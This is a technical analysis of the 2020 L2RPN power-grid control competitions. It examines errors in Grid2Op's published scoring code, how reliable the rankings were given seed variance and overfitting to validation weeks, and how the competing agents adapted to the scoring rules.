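The assumption of 200 steps is fairly realistic. In the tests in *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control*, the do-nothing agent survived a median of 229 steps. A greedy agent that acted above 90% loading survived a median of 1,014 steps and scored 37.9 on average. For a week-long scenario in which the do-nothing agent fails at step 229, the simple calculation gives 35 points for surviving 1,014 steps. The calculation seems to be in the right range, though this check is rough because it compares a median with an average over different scenarios.

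Real consumption and prices vary, so some steps are worth more than others. Surviving the evening peak avoids a larger blackout cost than surviving the same number of steps at night.

The scale becomes much harsher when the do-nothing agent fails early:

| Do-nothing agent fails after | Points lost per step short of this | Points earned per step beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| 15 steps | 6.67 | 0.040 |
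| 200 steps | 0.50 | 0.044 |
| 1,000 steps | 0.10 | 0.079 |
| 1,900 steps | 0.05 | 0.69 |

If the do-nothing agent fails after 15 steps, an agent that fails three steps sooner loses 20 points. To earn 20 points in the same scenario, an agent would have to survive 500 steps (almost 42 hours) longer than the do-nothing agent. If the do-nothing agent fails at about step 1,120 or later, surviving one step longer earns more points than failing one step sooner loses.

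An agent can fail early when a scenario starts with overloaded lines. It may try a sensible repair, make things slightly worse for a few minutes and score far below an agent that didn't try. A 20-point difference in one scenario changes the average over 24 scenarios by 0.83 points, while only 0.06 points separated second and third place in the adaptability track.

In their retrospective, Marot and colleagues called the normalization around 0 "sometimes a bit too harsh" and reported that agents lost up to 20 points for only a few steps. They suggested softening it for agents that do only slightly worse than the do-nothing agent, but didn't propose a formula.

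The reference points stayed in use after this criticism. For the 2022 competition, Serré and colleagues kept the range from -100 to 100 and a score of 0 for the do-nothing agent. Krame Kadurha and colleagues report that in the 2026 edition, the operating-cost part of the score is still -100 for an immediate failure, 0 for doing nothing and 80 for the theoretical agent that only reconnects lines.

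## What the published scoring code computes

The point values above follow the written rules. Anyone who wants to score an agent today can use `ScoreL2RPN2020`, a module in Grid2Op that RTE documents as computing the same score as the 2020 competitions. The module has the same reference agents and the same marks at -100, 0, 80 and 100, but parts of it don't match the rules:

- An agent that finishes with 20% lower losses than the reference agent gets about 84 points instead of 100.
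- A blackout costs at least 12 times the normal price of electricity.
- If the do-nothing agent survives but leaves a line disconnected, the module scores the scenario as if it had failed.

The public record doesn't show whether the competition servers ran these lines in 2020. The code's history suggests that the first two problems arose later, at least in their present form.

### Energy losses that are always zero

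The module sets the cost that earns 100 points at 80% of the energy losses of the reference agent that scores 80. It calculates those losses as production minus consumption, but it fills `prod_p_rp`, the variable for production, with `load_p`, which is consumption. The difference is always zero, so an agent would need a cost of zero to score 100. This is impossible because every line in use loses some energy.

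If *C* is the agent's cost and *R* the cost of the reference agent at 80, the scores above 80 are:

rules: score = 80 + 100 × (1 − *C*/*R*), up to 100

code: score = 80 + 20 × (1 − *C*/*R*)

In the example from the previous section, *R* was $201,600 for the week. An agent that cuts this by 20%, to $161,280, scores 100 under the rules and 80 + 20 × 0.2 = 84 in the code. In a quiet week, when the do-nothing agent also finishes, the same agent gets 20 points in the code instead of the 100 it would get under the rules.

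| Cost reduction | Rules, do-nothing agent fails | Code, do-nothing agent fails | Rules, quiet week | Code, quiet week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 83 | 80.6 | 15 | 3 |
| 10% | 90 | 82 | 50 | 10 |
| 20% | 100 | 84 | 100 | 20 |

Saving energy is thus worth a fifth of what the organizers intended.

The same calculation has another error, so correcting the variable wouldn't be enough. The module multiplies the losses by 0.8 but not by the price or the length of a time step, so the result is in megawatts instead of dollars. In the example, losses of 20 MW cost $100 per step, so the threshold for 100 points should be $80. With the right variable, the code would set it at 0.8 × 20 = 16, and a 20% saving would earn 84.8 points instead of 100. It would be simpler to take 80% of the reference agent's cost, which the module has already calculated and which consists only of losses.

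### The implied value of β

The code has no variable for β, the blackout factor whose value the rules don't specify, but we can calculate it from the other numbers.

For every step after a blackout, the module multiplies the grid's consumption in megawatts by the price of the most expensive generator on the grid. Prices are per megawatt-hour and a step lasts a twelfth of an hour, so the module should also divide by 12. It doesn't. With a consumption of 1,000 MW and a price of $60:

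- At the market price, one step of consumption costs 1,000 × 60 / 12 = $5,000.
- The code charges 1,000 × 60 = $60,000.

So β is 12 in this example. It can be higher, because the two prices come from different sets of generators. For losses and redispatching, RTE's cost function uses the most expensive generator that is running, while the blackout charge uses the most expensive one on the grid, whether or not it is running. If an idle plant costs $90, the blackout charge rises to $90,000 per step and β to 18. In general:

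β = 12 × (highest price of any generator / highest price of a running generator)

The cost function does follow the rules on redispatching. It applies the factor of 2 implicitly by adding up the absolute changes in output at all plants, so moving 100 MW from one plant to another counts as 200 MW.

The missing conversion used to be harmless. According to ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of Grid2Op* (2026), a copy of the project's release notes, RTE corrected the costs of losses and redispatching in version 1.7.0, from 2022, to fix a mix-up between megawatts and megawatt-hours in the code. According to the notes, this also affects `ScoreL2RPN2020`. Grid2Op's beta documentation includes an early version of a related training reward that uses the old calculation, multiplying losses in megawatts directly by the price. The current version in Grid2Op's documentation converts to megawatt-hours first.

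Originally, every cost was 12 times too high, including the blackout charge. The errors canceled out in the score, and β was the ratio of the two prices, which was at least 1. RTE then corrected the operating costs but not the blackout charge, which multiplied β by 12.

This doesn't change what an agent earns by surviving longer, because β cancels out there, but it makes redispatching much cheaper relative to a blackout. The table continues the example, in which the do-nothing agent fails after 200 steps and the price is constant:

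| Version of the score | β | Points lost by redispatching 100 MW for a day | Points lost by a blackout one day before the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code before 1.7.0 | 1 | 2.6 | 12.7 |
| Rules, with the β assumed earlier | 2 | 1.3 | 12.7 |
| Code from 1.7.0 on | 12 | 0.2 | 12.7 |

Researchers comparing two agents should score both with the same version of Grid2Op, because an agent that redispatches all week would lose about 18 points with the old code and 1.5 with the new.

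Upgrading can also inflate scores. The module saves the reference agents' costs and reuses them the next time. Before reusing them, it checks that they cover enough scenarios and steps, but not which cost function produced them. If costs saved before version 1.7.0 are still on disk, the reference cost is 12 times too high, and an agent that only matches the reference agent could score 80 + 20 × (1 − 1/12) = 98.3 points. RTE warns that the check is imperfect and that users may have to delete the saved results themselves.

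### When the do-nothing agent survives with a line out

The module compares the do-nothing agent's cost with the cost of the reference agent at 80 to decide whether the do-nothing agent finished a scenario. If the two costs are exactly equal, it uses the scale for quiet weeks. Otherwise, it uses the scale for weeks in which the do-nothing agent fails.

This works if every line stays in service, because neither agent then does anything and their costs are identical. It can fail after planned maintenance, because the reference agent reconnects the line when the work is done and the do-nothing agent leaves it disconnected. Power then keeps flowing through other lines in the do-nothing agent's grid, so the losses differ and the costs are no longer equal, even though both agents finish the scenario.

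Suppose the maintenance ends two days before the end of the week and the open line raises the losses from 20 to 21 MW. Over the remaining 576 steps this costs 576 × $5 = $2,880. The do-nothing agent's total is $204,480, against $201,600 for the reference agent. The code now awards 80 points for saving $2,880, or 1.4% of the cost:

| What the agent does | Cost | Score under the rules | Score in the code |
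|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the line out | $204,480 | 0 | 0 |
| Reconnects it a day late | $203,040 | 3.3 | 40 |
| Reconnects it at once | $201,600 | 6.7 | 80 |
| Reconnects it at once, but redispatches 100 MW for 15 minutes | $204,600 | Just below 0 | Just below 0 |

In the last row, three steps of redispatching cost $3,000, enough to lose all 80 points. On a normal scale, the same $3,000 would barely change the score.

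An overload could have the same effect as maintenance, because the do-nothing agent may lose a line and still finish the scenario, while the reference agent's lines never disconnect. An attack by the opponent would too, if nothing reconnected the line afterward.

Reconnecting a line can also raise losses, because power doesn't always divide among the lines in the way that minimizes them. When that happens, the reference agent costs more than the do-nothing agent, and the marks at 80 and 0 are in the wrong order. The interpolation function requires costs in increasing order but doesn't check them, so the resulting score has no clear meaning.

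The module could avoid all of this by comparing how many steps the two agents completed. It already has both numbers.

### Which code ranked the 2020 entries

According to CodaLab, the competition servers ran Grid2Op 1.2.2 during the validation and test phases of NeurIPS 2020. Participants could download the same Docker image, a package containing the installed software. The Grid2Op version had changed several times during the warm-up. BDonnot (2020) announced one of these changes, from 1.1.1 to 1.2.0, in a forum post after participants had reported problems.

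The scoring program seems to have been separate from Grid2Op, so we can't tell from the Grid2Op version how the servers calculated the score. In *3 TestAndFormatYourAgent.ipynb*, a notebook from an earlier L2RPN starting kit, one program runs the agent and another, `evaluate.py`, computes the score. According to a comment in the notebook, this is the command line used on the competition server. The 2020 organizers may well have kept this arrangement.

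The release notes also show that the module can't simply have been a copy of the server's program. In version 1.6.0, from 2021, RTE changed `ScoreL2RPN2020` "to reflect the score used during these competitions", because of an error involving the do-nothing agent and the agent that reconnects lines. Until then, the module had therefore differed from the official score.

This change probably also introduced the zero losses. The module still contains commented-out code for an earlier reference run, which did not use the reconnecting agent. That code reads production correctly from `prod_p`, but the lines that replaced it read `load_p` twice. Someone apparently copied the line for consumption and forgot to change the name. If so, the mistake dates from about half a year after the NeurIPS 2020 ranking.

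The higher β came later still, with the 2022 correction. If the 2020 servers used the cost function as it was then, β was probably close to 1 whenever an expensive generator was running, which would barely satisfy the written rule that β is greater than 1.

The equality test is harder to date. It made more sense with the old reference run, assuming the agent in that run also did nothing, because the two agents would then have had equal costs even after maintenance, unless an overload disconnected a line. But the written rules for 2020 already included the reconnecting agent. If the server's program also compared costs to decide whether the do-nothing agent had survived, it could have awarded 80 points for reconnecting a line.

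The forum exchange started by djmax008 doesn't settle this, because the rules and the published code both give about 0 in that case.

### Could it have changed a ranking?

The difference between the rules and the published code could have changed the ranking, but there is no evidence that it did. An agent that saves 2% of the losses in one quiet week gets 10 points under the rules and 2 on the published code's scale. This changes its average over 24 scenarios by 0.33 points, which is more than the gap between second and third place in the adaptability track. The zero losses probably came too late to affect the ranking, but the missing price would have had almost the same effect if the server's program also left it out.

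The equality test could have had a larger effect on the scores. In the maintenance example, an agent that reconnects the line at once scores 73 points more than it would under the written rules, which raises its average by 3 points. The effect on the ranking may have been smaller, since every agent that reconnected the line without other expenses would have gained about the same. An agent that also paid for a little redispatching would not have received this gain.

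The published code is somewhat more likely to have affected the 2021 results. RTE announced that it would rank the entries with version 1.6.1, which came after the change that probably introduced the zero losses. The 2021 score class in Grid2Op calls the 2020 function for the operating-cost part of the score. If the server used this class, teams that reduced losses received much less credit than the 2020 rules would have given them.

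Grid2Op's 2022 score class also builds on the 2020 module but uses a different cost function. An older copy of the module in Grid2Op's documentation has the same errors as the current one. The release notes up to version 1.12.3, from February 2026, list no correction.

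## The 24 hidden weeks of the NeurIPS 2020 competition

The organizers ranked each NeurIPS 2020 entry by its average score over 24 weeks of grid operation that the teams had never seen. The Chinese technology company Baidu won the robustness track by such a clear margin that it would probably have won on other weeks too. The scores of the teams below it were much closer, and slightly different line failures could have changed their order.

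### How the organizers chose the weeks

The organizers generated the chronics with ChroniX2Grid, an open-source tool that teams could also use to make more training data. Teams therefore knew what kind of weeks to expect, but not which ones the organizers had picked.

The organizers chose two weeks from each month of the year for the test. Marot and colleagues wanted them to cover the different problems operators face, such as overloads from high consumption or high renewable production. The rules on CodaLab describe the weeks as "cherry picked to offer different levels of difficulty", without the breakdown into easy, medium and hard that Marot gave for 2019. Because the weeks were hand-picked, an agent's average over all 24 does not estimate how it would do in a typical week.

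According to the rules, the weeks could start on different weekdays, but *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems* (Omnes, Marot and Donnot, 2020) describes all 24 test weeks as running from Monday to Sunday. If this is right, every week ended with a weekend, when consumption is usually lower, so an agent that survived until Friday night had probably got through the hardest part.

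In the robustness track, agents also faced the opponent. It could attack ten of the grid's 59 lines, the same ones that went out of service for planned maintenance, so agents had already seen outages on these lines in training. Once a day, at a random time, it disconnected one of them for four hours, so one of the ten was out for about a sixth of the time. It was more likely to pick a line carrying more than its usual load. Teams knew these rules and could train against the opponent, but they couldn't know when it would attack during the test.

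### What teams saw before the final run

During the warm-up phase, from July 8 to mid-August 2020, the organizers were still adjusting the software and the difficulty of the validation weeks. The validation phase then ran until the end of October. Each team could make up to 20 submissions a day and 1,000 in total, each no larger than 500 MB.

After each submission, the team saw how long its agent had survived in every validation week. The team could also download the score for each week, the cost at each time step and an animation of one week. A team might learn that its agent always failed on a Thursday morning in February, change a rule and try again a few minutes later. Marot and colleagues counted 64 teams on the leaderboard and more than 2,700 submissions in this phase, or about 42 per team. The 2019 competition had received 200 to 300 submissions, and the WCCI competition earlier in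 2020, 700 to 800.

When the validation phase closed, the organizers ran each team's last submission once on 24 new weeks, which they had chosen by the same method. The adaptability track on CodaLab had the same rule.

An agent had 30 minutes for all 24 weeks (an older passage in the rules gives 20), or 37 milliseconds for each of the 48,384 time steps. CodaLab lists a speed of 618 steps per second for the fast version of the simulator on a desktop computer. At that speed, simulating the 24 weeks takes 78 seconds. If testing an action takes as long as simulating a step, testing 200 actions takes about a third of a second, and an agent has time to do this at roughly one step in nine. Testing all the topology actions, of which there are almost 67,000, would take 108 seconds, so an agent could do it only about 16 times in the whole test.

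### The final ranking

These are the leading entries in both tracks:

| Place | Robustness track | Score | Adaptability track | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rl_agent (Baidu) | 59.26 | rl_agent (Baidu) | 51.06 |
| 2 | binbinchen (Huawei) | 46.89 | kunjietang (Huawei) | 49.32 |
| 3 | lujixiang (State Grid of China) | 44.62 | lujixiang (State Grid of China) | 49.26 |
| 4 | djmax008 (GEIRI) | 43.16 | djmax008 (GEIRI) | 42.70 |
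| 5 | tlEEmCES | 41.38 | TonyS | 28.02 |
| 6 | jianda | 39.68 | taka | 27.94 |
| 7 | UN_aiGridOp | 34.72 | yzm | 19.76 |
| 8 | yzm | 33.50 | UN_aiGridOp | 16.76 |
| 9 | Konstantin | 30.38 | var764 | 15.24 |
| 10 | panda0246 | 27.36 | PowerRangers | 12.86 |
| 11 | taka | 26.73 | mwasserer | 7.10 |

The same four organizations took the first four places in both tracks, in the same order. (Later papers often call Baidu's agent SAS, for "Search with Action Set", after the method in the team's paper, *Action Set Based Policy Optimization for Safe Power Grid Management* (2021).) About 15 teams in the robustness track scored above 25, roughly the level of the organizers' expert system, but only about half as many did in the adaptability track. Marot and colleagues suggest that training on the robustness track's smaller grid required less computing power.

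Second and third place in the adaptability track were 0.06 points apart. Each score is an average over 24 weeks, so a difference of 1.44 points in a single week would be enough to produce this gap. If the do-nothing agent fails after 200 steps of that week, an agent earns 1.44 points by surviving 33 steps longer, which is less than three hours. In the robustness track, second place paid $4,000 and third place $2,000. The adaptability track had the same total prize money, so if the organizers divided it in the same way, second place also paid $2,000 more than third in that track.

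### How much a score depends on luck

An agent's score can vary a lot from run to run, even on the same weeks. For *Managing power grids through topology actions* (2023), Lehna, Viebahn and colleagues obtained the original 24 test weeks of the robustness track from the organizers and ran several agents on them 30 times, each time with a different random seed, the number that starts the simulator's random-number generator. Changing the seed changes when the opponent attacks and may change which lines it chooses.

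One of these agents was a set of rules that Huawei's team had written in 2020 as a teacher for its learning agent. It averaged 38.44 points, with a standard deviation of 4.19. Its best run scored 47.42, which would have come second on the official leaderboard, and its worst scored 30.46, which would have come ninth.

If two agents' scores vary independently by 4.2 points, the difference between them varies by about 6 points. Baidu's lead of 12.4 points in the robustness track is about twice that, so it was probably not luck. The next five teams were within 7.2 points of each other, and their order could easily have been different in another run. If all entries faced the same seed, they would have shared some of the luck, and the order would be somewhat more reliable. The adaptability track tested agents on different energy mixes instead of attacks, so these numbers don't apply to it directly.

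Lehna and colleagues also improved the rules, mainly by preparing for the loss of a line and by returning the grid to its original layout in quiet periods. The new version averaged 48.90. A learning agent with the same additions averaged 49.12, and a statistical test found no significant difference. Both had some runs that scored below 42 and others above 58, so comparing only one run of each could have made either appear far ahead.

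The learning agent finished only four of the 24 weeks in every one of the 30 runs, two in May and two in July. The improved rules did so for three of these four, and no other agent finished any week every time. Each agent had a single attempt in the official test, so completing a week there is weak evidence that the agent could handle that week reliably.

### Validation scores and the team that overfitted

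Marot and colleagues report that the best teams finished in the same order in the validation and test phases, with similar scores. They conclude that scoring agents on 24 weeks was robust.

Omnes and colleagues list scores for the top three in the robustness track that differ from the final scores and are probably the validation scores. *PowRL* (Chauhan, Baranwal and Basumatary, 2022), a paper about a later agent, gives the same three scores for a set of hidden weeks that includes dec16.2. This can't be the final test set, because the final set's two December weeks were dec12.1 and dec12.2.

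| Agent | Probable validation score | Final score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| rl_agent | 61.05 | 59.26 | -1.8 |
| binbinchen | 52.42 | 46.89 | -5.5 |
| lujixiang | 45.00 | 44.62 | -0.4 |

The order is the same, although Huawei's agent lost more than 5 points. Until ten days before the end of the validation phase, Baidu's agent had been stuck at about 45 points, like those of the other two teams. A new training method then raised its score sharply, and it kept almost all of that gain on the new weeks in the final test.

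UN_aiGridOp was the exception, losing 10 points between validation and test. This team had won the contest for open submissions, in which teams shared their code during the competition. Marot and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting, meaning the team had adapted its agent to the validation weeks in ways that didn't help on other weeks. They don't say which track this was in. If it was the robustness track, the team had scored almost 45 in validation, about the same as the eventual third place.

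A team can overfit without looking at the details of a week. Suppose it submits 20 equally good versions of an agent, and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 4.2 points. The best of the 20 will score about 8 points above the true average, and a team that keeps this version should expect to lose those 8 points on new weeks. The single final run on new weeks kept this bias out of the ranking.

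### Weeks that no agent finished

No agent finished 9 of the 24 test weeks in the robustness track. Almost all of them were in the colder months, when consumption is high and the lines are more heavily loaded. After the competition, Marot and colleagues looked at the state of the grid when the agents failed and judged whether better actions could have saved it:

| Weeks | What an agent would have needed |
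|---|---|
| jan28.1, apr42.2, oct21.1, nov34.1 | Topology actions alone, though the week was hard |
| feb40.1, march07.2, dec12.2 | Topology actions combined with redispatching |
| nov34.2, dec12.1 | Probably tools that agents didn't have, such as voltage control or disconnecting some consumers |

By this account, better agents could have finished seven of the nine weeks. The judgments are rough because nobody knows the best sequence of actions on a grid of this size. Marot and colleagues seem to contradict themselves about dec12.1. They list it as nearly impossible, but in a closer look at that week they write that a human could most probably have handled the attack that ended Baidu's run.

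The adaptability track had seven weeks that no agent finished. Three of them were apparently infeasible because many lines were already overloaded in the first time step, before the agent could prepare. The organizers had not filtered out such starts and afterward recommended doing so.

An agent that scores about 0 in these three weeks and 80 in the other 21 averages 70. Baidu's 51.06 looks somewhat better against this ceiling of 70 than against 80.

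Infeasible weeks can also affect the ranking, because the scale below 0 is steep when the do-nothing agent fails early. If the do-nothing agent fails after four steps, an agent that fails after three loses 25 points, which lowers its average over the 24 weeks by about 1 point and could lower its rank.

Weeks that no agent could finish were still common after 2020. According to *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Power Network Topology Control* (2023), even the best agents still failed in over 30% of the L2RPN test scenarios. In the 2020 test, even a team that could switch to the best agent for each week would have failed in 9 of the 24 weeks (38%) in the robustness track and 7 (29%) in the adaptability track.

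### More renewable energy than in training

For the adaptability track, the organizers supplied training data for five energy mixes, with between 10% and 30% of production from renewables. They announced that the test would use unknown mixes within this range. The actual test had four:

| Mix | Share of renewables | Result |
|---|---|---|
| mix01 | 17% | At least one agent finished every week |
| mix02 | 22% | At least one agent finished every week |
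| mix03 | 27% | Some weeks unfinished, two of them apparently infeasible |
| mix04 | 32% | Some weeks unfinished, one of them apparently infeasible |

The last mix, mix04, was slightly outside the training range. Marot and colleagues describe it as an additional test of whether agents could extrapolate, which turned out to be difficult. A more specific problem may explain much of this difficulty. In the other hard weeks of the mix, a lot of renewable production had to leave the area around substation 61, but the lines there couldn't carry it, and lines in the south of the grid were sometimes overloaded at the same time.

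The results don't distinguish between the two explanations. Agents also failed in weeks with 27% renewables, well within the training range, so more renewable production probably makes the grid harder to run whether or not an agent has trained on that share. To test extrapolation, the organizers could have trained a second group of agents on data that included 32% renewables and compared the two groups on the same weeks.

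### An agent that had never met the opponent

The robustness track used the same grid as the WCCI competition from earlier in 2020, and the organizers describe the opponent as the only major difference between the two. This allowed Omnes and colleagues to run agents from each competition on the other one's scenarios:

| Agent | Had trained for | WCCI, no attacks | NeurIPS, with attacks | Share of score lost |
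|---|---|---|---|---|
| rl_agent | NeurIPS | 71.21 | 61.05 | 14% |
| binbinchen | NeurIPS | 63.97 | 52.42 | 18% |
| lujixiang | NeurIPS | 73.73 | 45.00 | 39% |
| zenghsh3 | WCCI | 58.21 | 19.10 | 67% |
| Only reconnects lines | No training | 25.75 | 10.76 | 58% |
| Do-nothing agent | No training | 0 | 0 | |

The score of zenghsh3, one of the best agents in the WCCI competition, fell from 58.21 to 19.10 when the opponent attacked its lines. The three agents that had trained with the opponent did much better under attack. They also beat zenghsh3 on the WCCI scenarios, which had no attacks. Omnes and colleagues take this as a sign that training against an opponent makes agents better in general as well as more robust.

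They add that they can't be sure, because zenghsh3 was the only strong WCCI agent they tested. There are other reasons for caution. The NeurIPS teams had several more months to work on their agents and could learn from the WCCI winner's published code. Zenghsh3 and rl_agent also both came from Baidu, so comparing them partly compares the company's older and newer methods. A fair test would train the same agent twice, once with the opponent and once without.

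The cross-test better supports the narrower point that a good score in one competition was a poor guide to the next, even on the same grid. Zenghsh3 lost about the same share of its score as an agent that only reconnects lines, so whatever it had learned about running the grid without attacks gave it little protection when lines started to fail. The WCCI winners, from the Korean institute KAIST, also did poorly in the NeurIPS competition, though they didn't take part very actively.

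On the WCCI scenarios, lujixiang had the highest score even though it failed in one of them. Omnes and colleagues attribute the score to lower energy losses.

### Running the 2020 agents again

After the competition, the organizers kept the robustness track open until November 2022 so that researchers could compare new agents with the winners. Chauhan and colleagues used the track to test their agent, PowRL. They also ran agents on another 24 weeks, which the starting kit had included for practice.

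| Agent | Hidden weeks | Practice weeks |
|---|---|---|
| PowRL | 61.48 | 59.69 |
| rl_agent | 61.05 | 61.06 |
| binbinchen | 52.42 | 3.96 |
| lujixiang | 45.00 | 53.96 |
| Expert system | 22.53 | 51.44 |

Baidu's agent scored almost exactly the same on both sets. The expert system gained 29 points and came within 10 points of the winner, although the organizers had generated both sets in a similar way. (The code for lujixiang no longer worked, so its score on the practice weeks comes from a talk by the team.)

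Chauhan and colleagues write that PowRL tops the leaderboard, but it leads Baidu's agent by only 0.43 points, a tenth of the standard deviation that Lehna and colleagues found between runs of the same agent. Baidu's agent scored higher on the practice weeks.

Huawei's agent scored 3.96 and didn't finish a single practice week. A software problem seems a more likely cause than overfitting, which Chauhan and colleagues blame. In their test on the WCCI scenarios, which used a different scale, the agent scored 51.1, barely above the do-nothing agent's 50.1. But when Omnes and colleagues ran it on the WCCI competition in 2020, it scored 63.97, against 0 for the do-nothing agent. An agent that had overfitted to the NeurIPS weeks should have failed in both WCCI tests. Lehna and colleagues also found that Huawei's learning agent did poorly with all 30 seeds under Grid2Op 1.7.1, a version from about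 two years after the competition, and they left it out of their comparison.

An old agent may therefore score low only because it no longer runs properly. Researchers can check this by first reproducing its official score on the original weeks with the software version from the competition.

### Test sets since 2020

Some later researchers have used repeated runs. *HUGO* (2024) used 52 weeks from the 2022 competition and 20 seeds, because results varied so much between seeds. *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* also used 20 seeds, on the 2022 test environment. Its greedy agent averaged 37.91, and a learning agent descended from Huawei's approach averaged 37.13. With standard deviations of about 4 points and 20 runs each, the standard error of this difference is about 1.3 points, so the two are indistinguishable. Another agent, TopoAgentFix, averaged 41.81, a lead over the greedy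 agent that is too large to be chance but that a single run of each could easily have missed.

Other recent papers have chosen their own test sets, which makes their results hard to compare with the competition or with each other:

- *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (2026) used the 36-substation grid from 2020, but with only ten scenarios of three days each. With ten scenarios, a single one that goes from 80 points to 0 changes the average by 8 points.
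- *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) tested on 100 scenarios of up to three weeks, on the small 14-substation grid.
- *Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026) retraced the development of L2RPN agents on the same small grid. It held back 10% of 1,004 four-week chronics for testing.

The second and third of these test sets contain far more simulated time than the 24 weeks of the 2020 competition. But the small grid is much easier to search, and the researchers, unlike the organizers, didn't pick scenarios for their difficulty. None of these three papers reports how the 2020 winners do on the original test weeks.

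The 2026 edition of the competition used far more weeks than the 2020 one, with 208 for validation and another 208 for the final test. An entry by Krame Kadurha and colleagues illustrates why this helps. They changed a single setting in their agent, and the new version scored 16.5 points higher than the old one on ten weeks of training data. When they submitted it, their score over the 208 validation weeks rose by only 0.78 points, which could be chance. In another comparison on ten weeks, before the final test, the new version scored 4.2 points lower, and they went back to the old one.

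Testing on more weeks didn't make the validation and final scores match. Krame Kadurha and colleagues' agent finished 184 of the 208 validation weeks and 189 of the 208 final weeks, but its score fell from 72.93 to 64.39. They haven't found the cause.

The final set may have contained more quiet weeks, in which even the do-nothing agent survives. Under the 2020 rules, an agent usually scores about 0 points instead of 80 for finishing such a week. Operating cost makes up 80% of the 2026 score, so if the same rule still applies, the agent would lose about 64 points for each additional quiet week. About 28 more quiet weeks would explain the whole drop. In the team's tests, the do-nothing agent finished 152 of 764 weeks, which suggests around 41 quiet weeks in a set of 208. Two random sets would rarely differ by as many as 28, so either the organizers chose the final weeks differently or quiet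 weeks explain only part of the drop.

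## How agents adapted to the 2020 score

Most successful teams in 2020 built agents that kept the grid running for as long as possible, which was also the organizers' main aim. These agents used redispatching when it helped, despite its cost, and did little to reduce energy losses. At least one agent used a trick that worked only because of how the simulator counted waiting times. In the only documented breach of the rules, an entrant had two accounts.

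### Training for survival

When prices and consumption are steady, an agent's score for a week depends almost entirely on how long it survives, up to the 80 points for finishing. Baidu's team trained its agent on survival time alone, which was very close to the official score but left out the cost of redispatching and the points for cutting losses.

*Action Set Based Policy Optimization for Safe Power Grid Management* describes an agent with a neural network that rates topology actions. In each round of training, the team made many copies of the network with small random changes, ran them through scenarios and shifted the network toward the copies with the highest total reward. According to the paper, each round used 10,000 scenarios and took about an hour on 500 processors.

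In 2019, Ramapuram Matavalam and colleagues had no success with a similar reward, because it did not reflect how close the lines were to their limits. Baidu's agent got that information from the simulator. At each decision, it simulated the 100 actions its neural network rated highest and discarded those that broke a rule. From the rest, it chose the action that minimized the loading on the most heavily loaded line, regardless of cost.

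Accounts of Baidu's training reward differ. Van der Sar and colleagues list no training reward, only the loading formula. Baidu's own paper defines the reward in general terms, as a bonus for each safe step minus the cost of operations. Marot and colleagues say the reward was survival time only. Their description is the most specific and fits the training method, but the reward may also have included a small cost term.

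Some other leading teams did include losses in their rewards:

| Agent | Result | Training reward |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu | First in both NeurIPS tracks | Survival time |
| Huawei (binbinchen) | Second in the robustness track | Low loading on the fullest line; -300 for a blackout, +500 for finishing |
| State Grid of China (lujixiang) | Third in both NeurIPS tracks | Four terms, one of them the cost of losses and redispatching |
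| KAIST | First in WCCI 2020 | Consumption divided by production, minus 0.9; -1 for a blackout |

KAIST's reward rises as losses fall, but it mostly rewards survival. If a grid consuming 1,000 MW loses 20 MW, the agent earns 0.080 per step. Cutting the losses by a fifth raises this to 0.084. Surviving one more step therefore earns the agent about 20 times as much as cutting one step's losses by a fifth.

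### Idle until a line is nearly full

All the leading agents acted only when a line was close to its limit. GEIRI's agent had introduced this rule in 2019, and van der Sar and colleagues report that every later competition solution they reviewed used it. The threshold averaged 93% loading and was somewhat higher on larger grids.

Idling when the grid was in no danger avoided mistakes, which were common. In the WCCI competition, only 7 of 50 teams scored above the do-nothing agent, according to *1st Place at L2RPN Challenge 2020 WCCI*, an account by a member of the KAIST team. Idling also meant that the learning agent no longer had to learn that doing nothing is usually best. It didn't save money, because topology actions were free.

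Marot and colleagues counted 299 substation changes by Baidu's agent across the robustness scenarios, 296 by State Grid's and 173 by Huawei's. An agent that survived most of the 24 weeks therefore left the substations alone about 99% of the time. More than 70% of the interventions consisted of a single change, after which the agent went back to doing nothing.

The rule also helped agents stay within the time limit, which allowed them to test 100 actions at only about one step in five, because idling saved computing time for the steps where they needed to act. It was a harmless adaptation to the competition's time limit as much as to the grid.

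Simulating actions was also allowed, and it was recommended on CodaLab because real operators do the same. All top-ten teams did so, including those with learning agents, which Marot and colleagues take as a sign that the teams didn't fully trust what their agents had learned. Baidu's tests support that caution. Its agent did about as well as earlier reinforcement-learning methods when it considered only the neural network's top-rated action, and it improved steadily as it considered more candidates.

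Agents could score well without any learning by simulating actions from a good list. Huawei's rule-based expert agent scored 40 to 45 points. An agent trained to imitate it scored about 40, and further reinforcement learning raised this to nearly 50. The runner-up in the adaptability track, kunjietang, had no learned part and finished 1.74 points behind Baidu.

These hand-written rules make it hard to tell how much of a score came from learning. *RL2Grid* (2025), a benchmark for learning agents on power grids, includes a standard set of rules written with grid operators because the rules varied so much between L2RPN entries.

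### Paying to survive

Most of the leading teams in the robustness track used redispatching. Marot and colleagues count four of the top five and nine of the top ten, and they think redispatching was probably necessary in the hard weeks despite its cost. Huawei's agent seems to have been the exception in the top five, since van der Sar and colleagues list only bus splitting and line switching for it.

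The organizers' prices encouraged this. In the running example, each additional step of operation saves $9,900, and redispatching 100 MW costs $1,000 per step. An agent can therefore redispatch 100 MW for almost ten hours to delay a blackout by one hour and still lower its total cost. With a β of 1 instead of 2, the limit would be almost five hours.

Redispatching was less common in the adaptability track, though the sources disagree on how many of the top teams used it. Marot and colleagues say three of the top five did. But they also describe kunjietang's agent as using only topology actions, and van der Sar and colleagues list only topology actions for Baidu's and State Grid's agents in this track. If these descriptions are right, at most two of the top five redispatched.

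### What one simple rule earned

One reference agent does nothing except reconnect lines as soon as the rules allow. It scored 25.75 on the WCCI scenarios and 10.76 on the NeurIPS robustness track scenarios. If the official ranking used the same WCCI scenarios, this agent would have beaten at least 43 of the 50 teams.

The rule earned this much partly because the do-nothing agent, which sets the zero point, performs so poorly. It leaves lines disconnected after maintenance, and after several such outages even an ordinary evening peak may cause a blackout. An entry could therefore earn points for reconnecting lines, a routine task for any operator, before it solved any difficult problem.

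Some of the 25.75 points might also come from the equality test in the published scoring code, if the competition server used it too.

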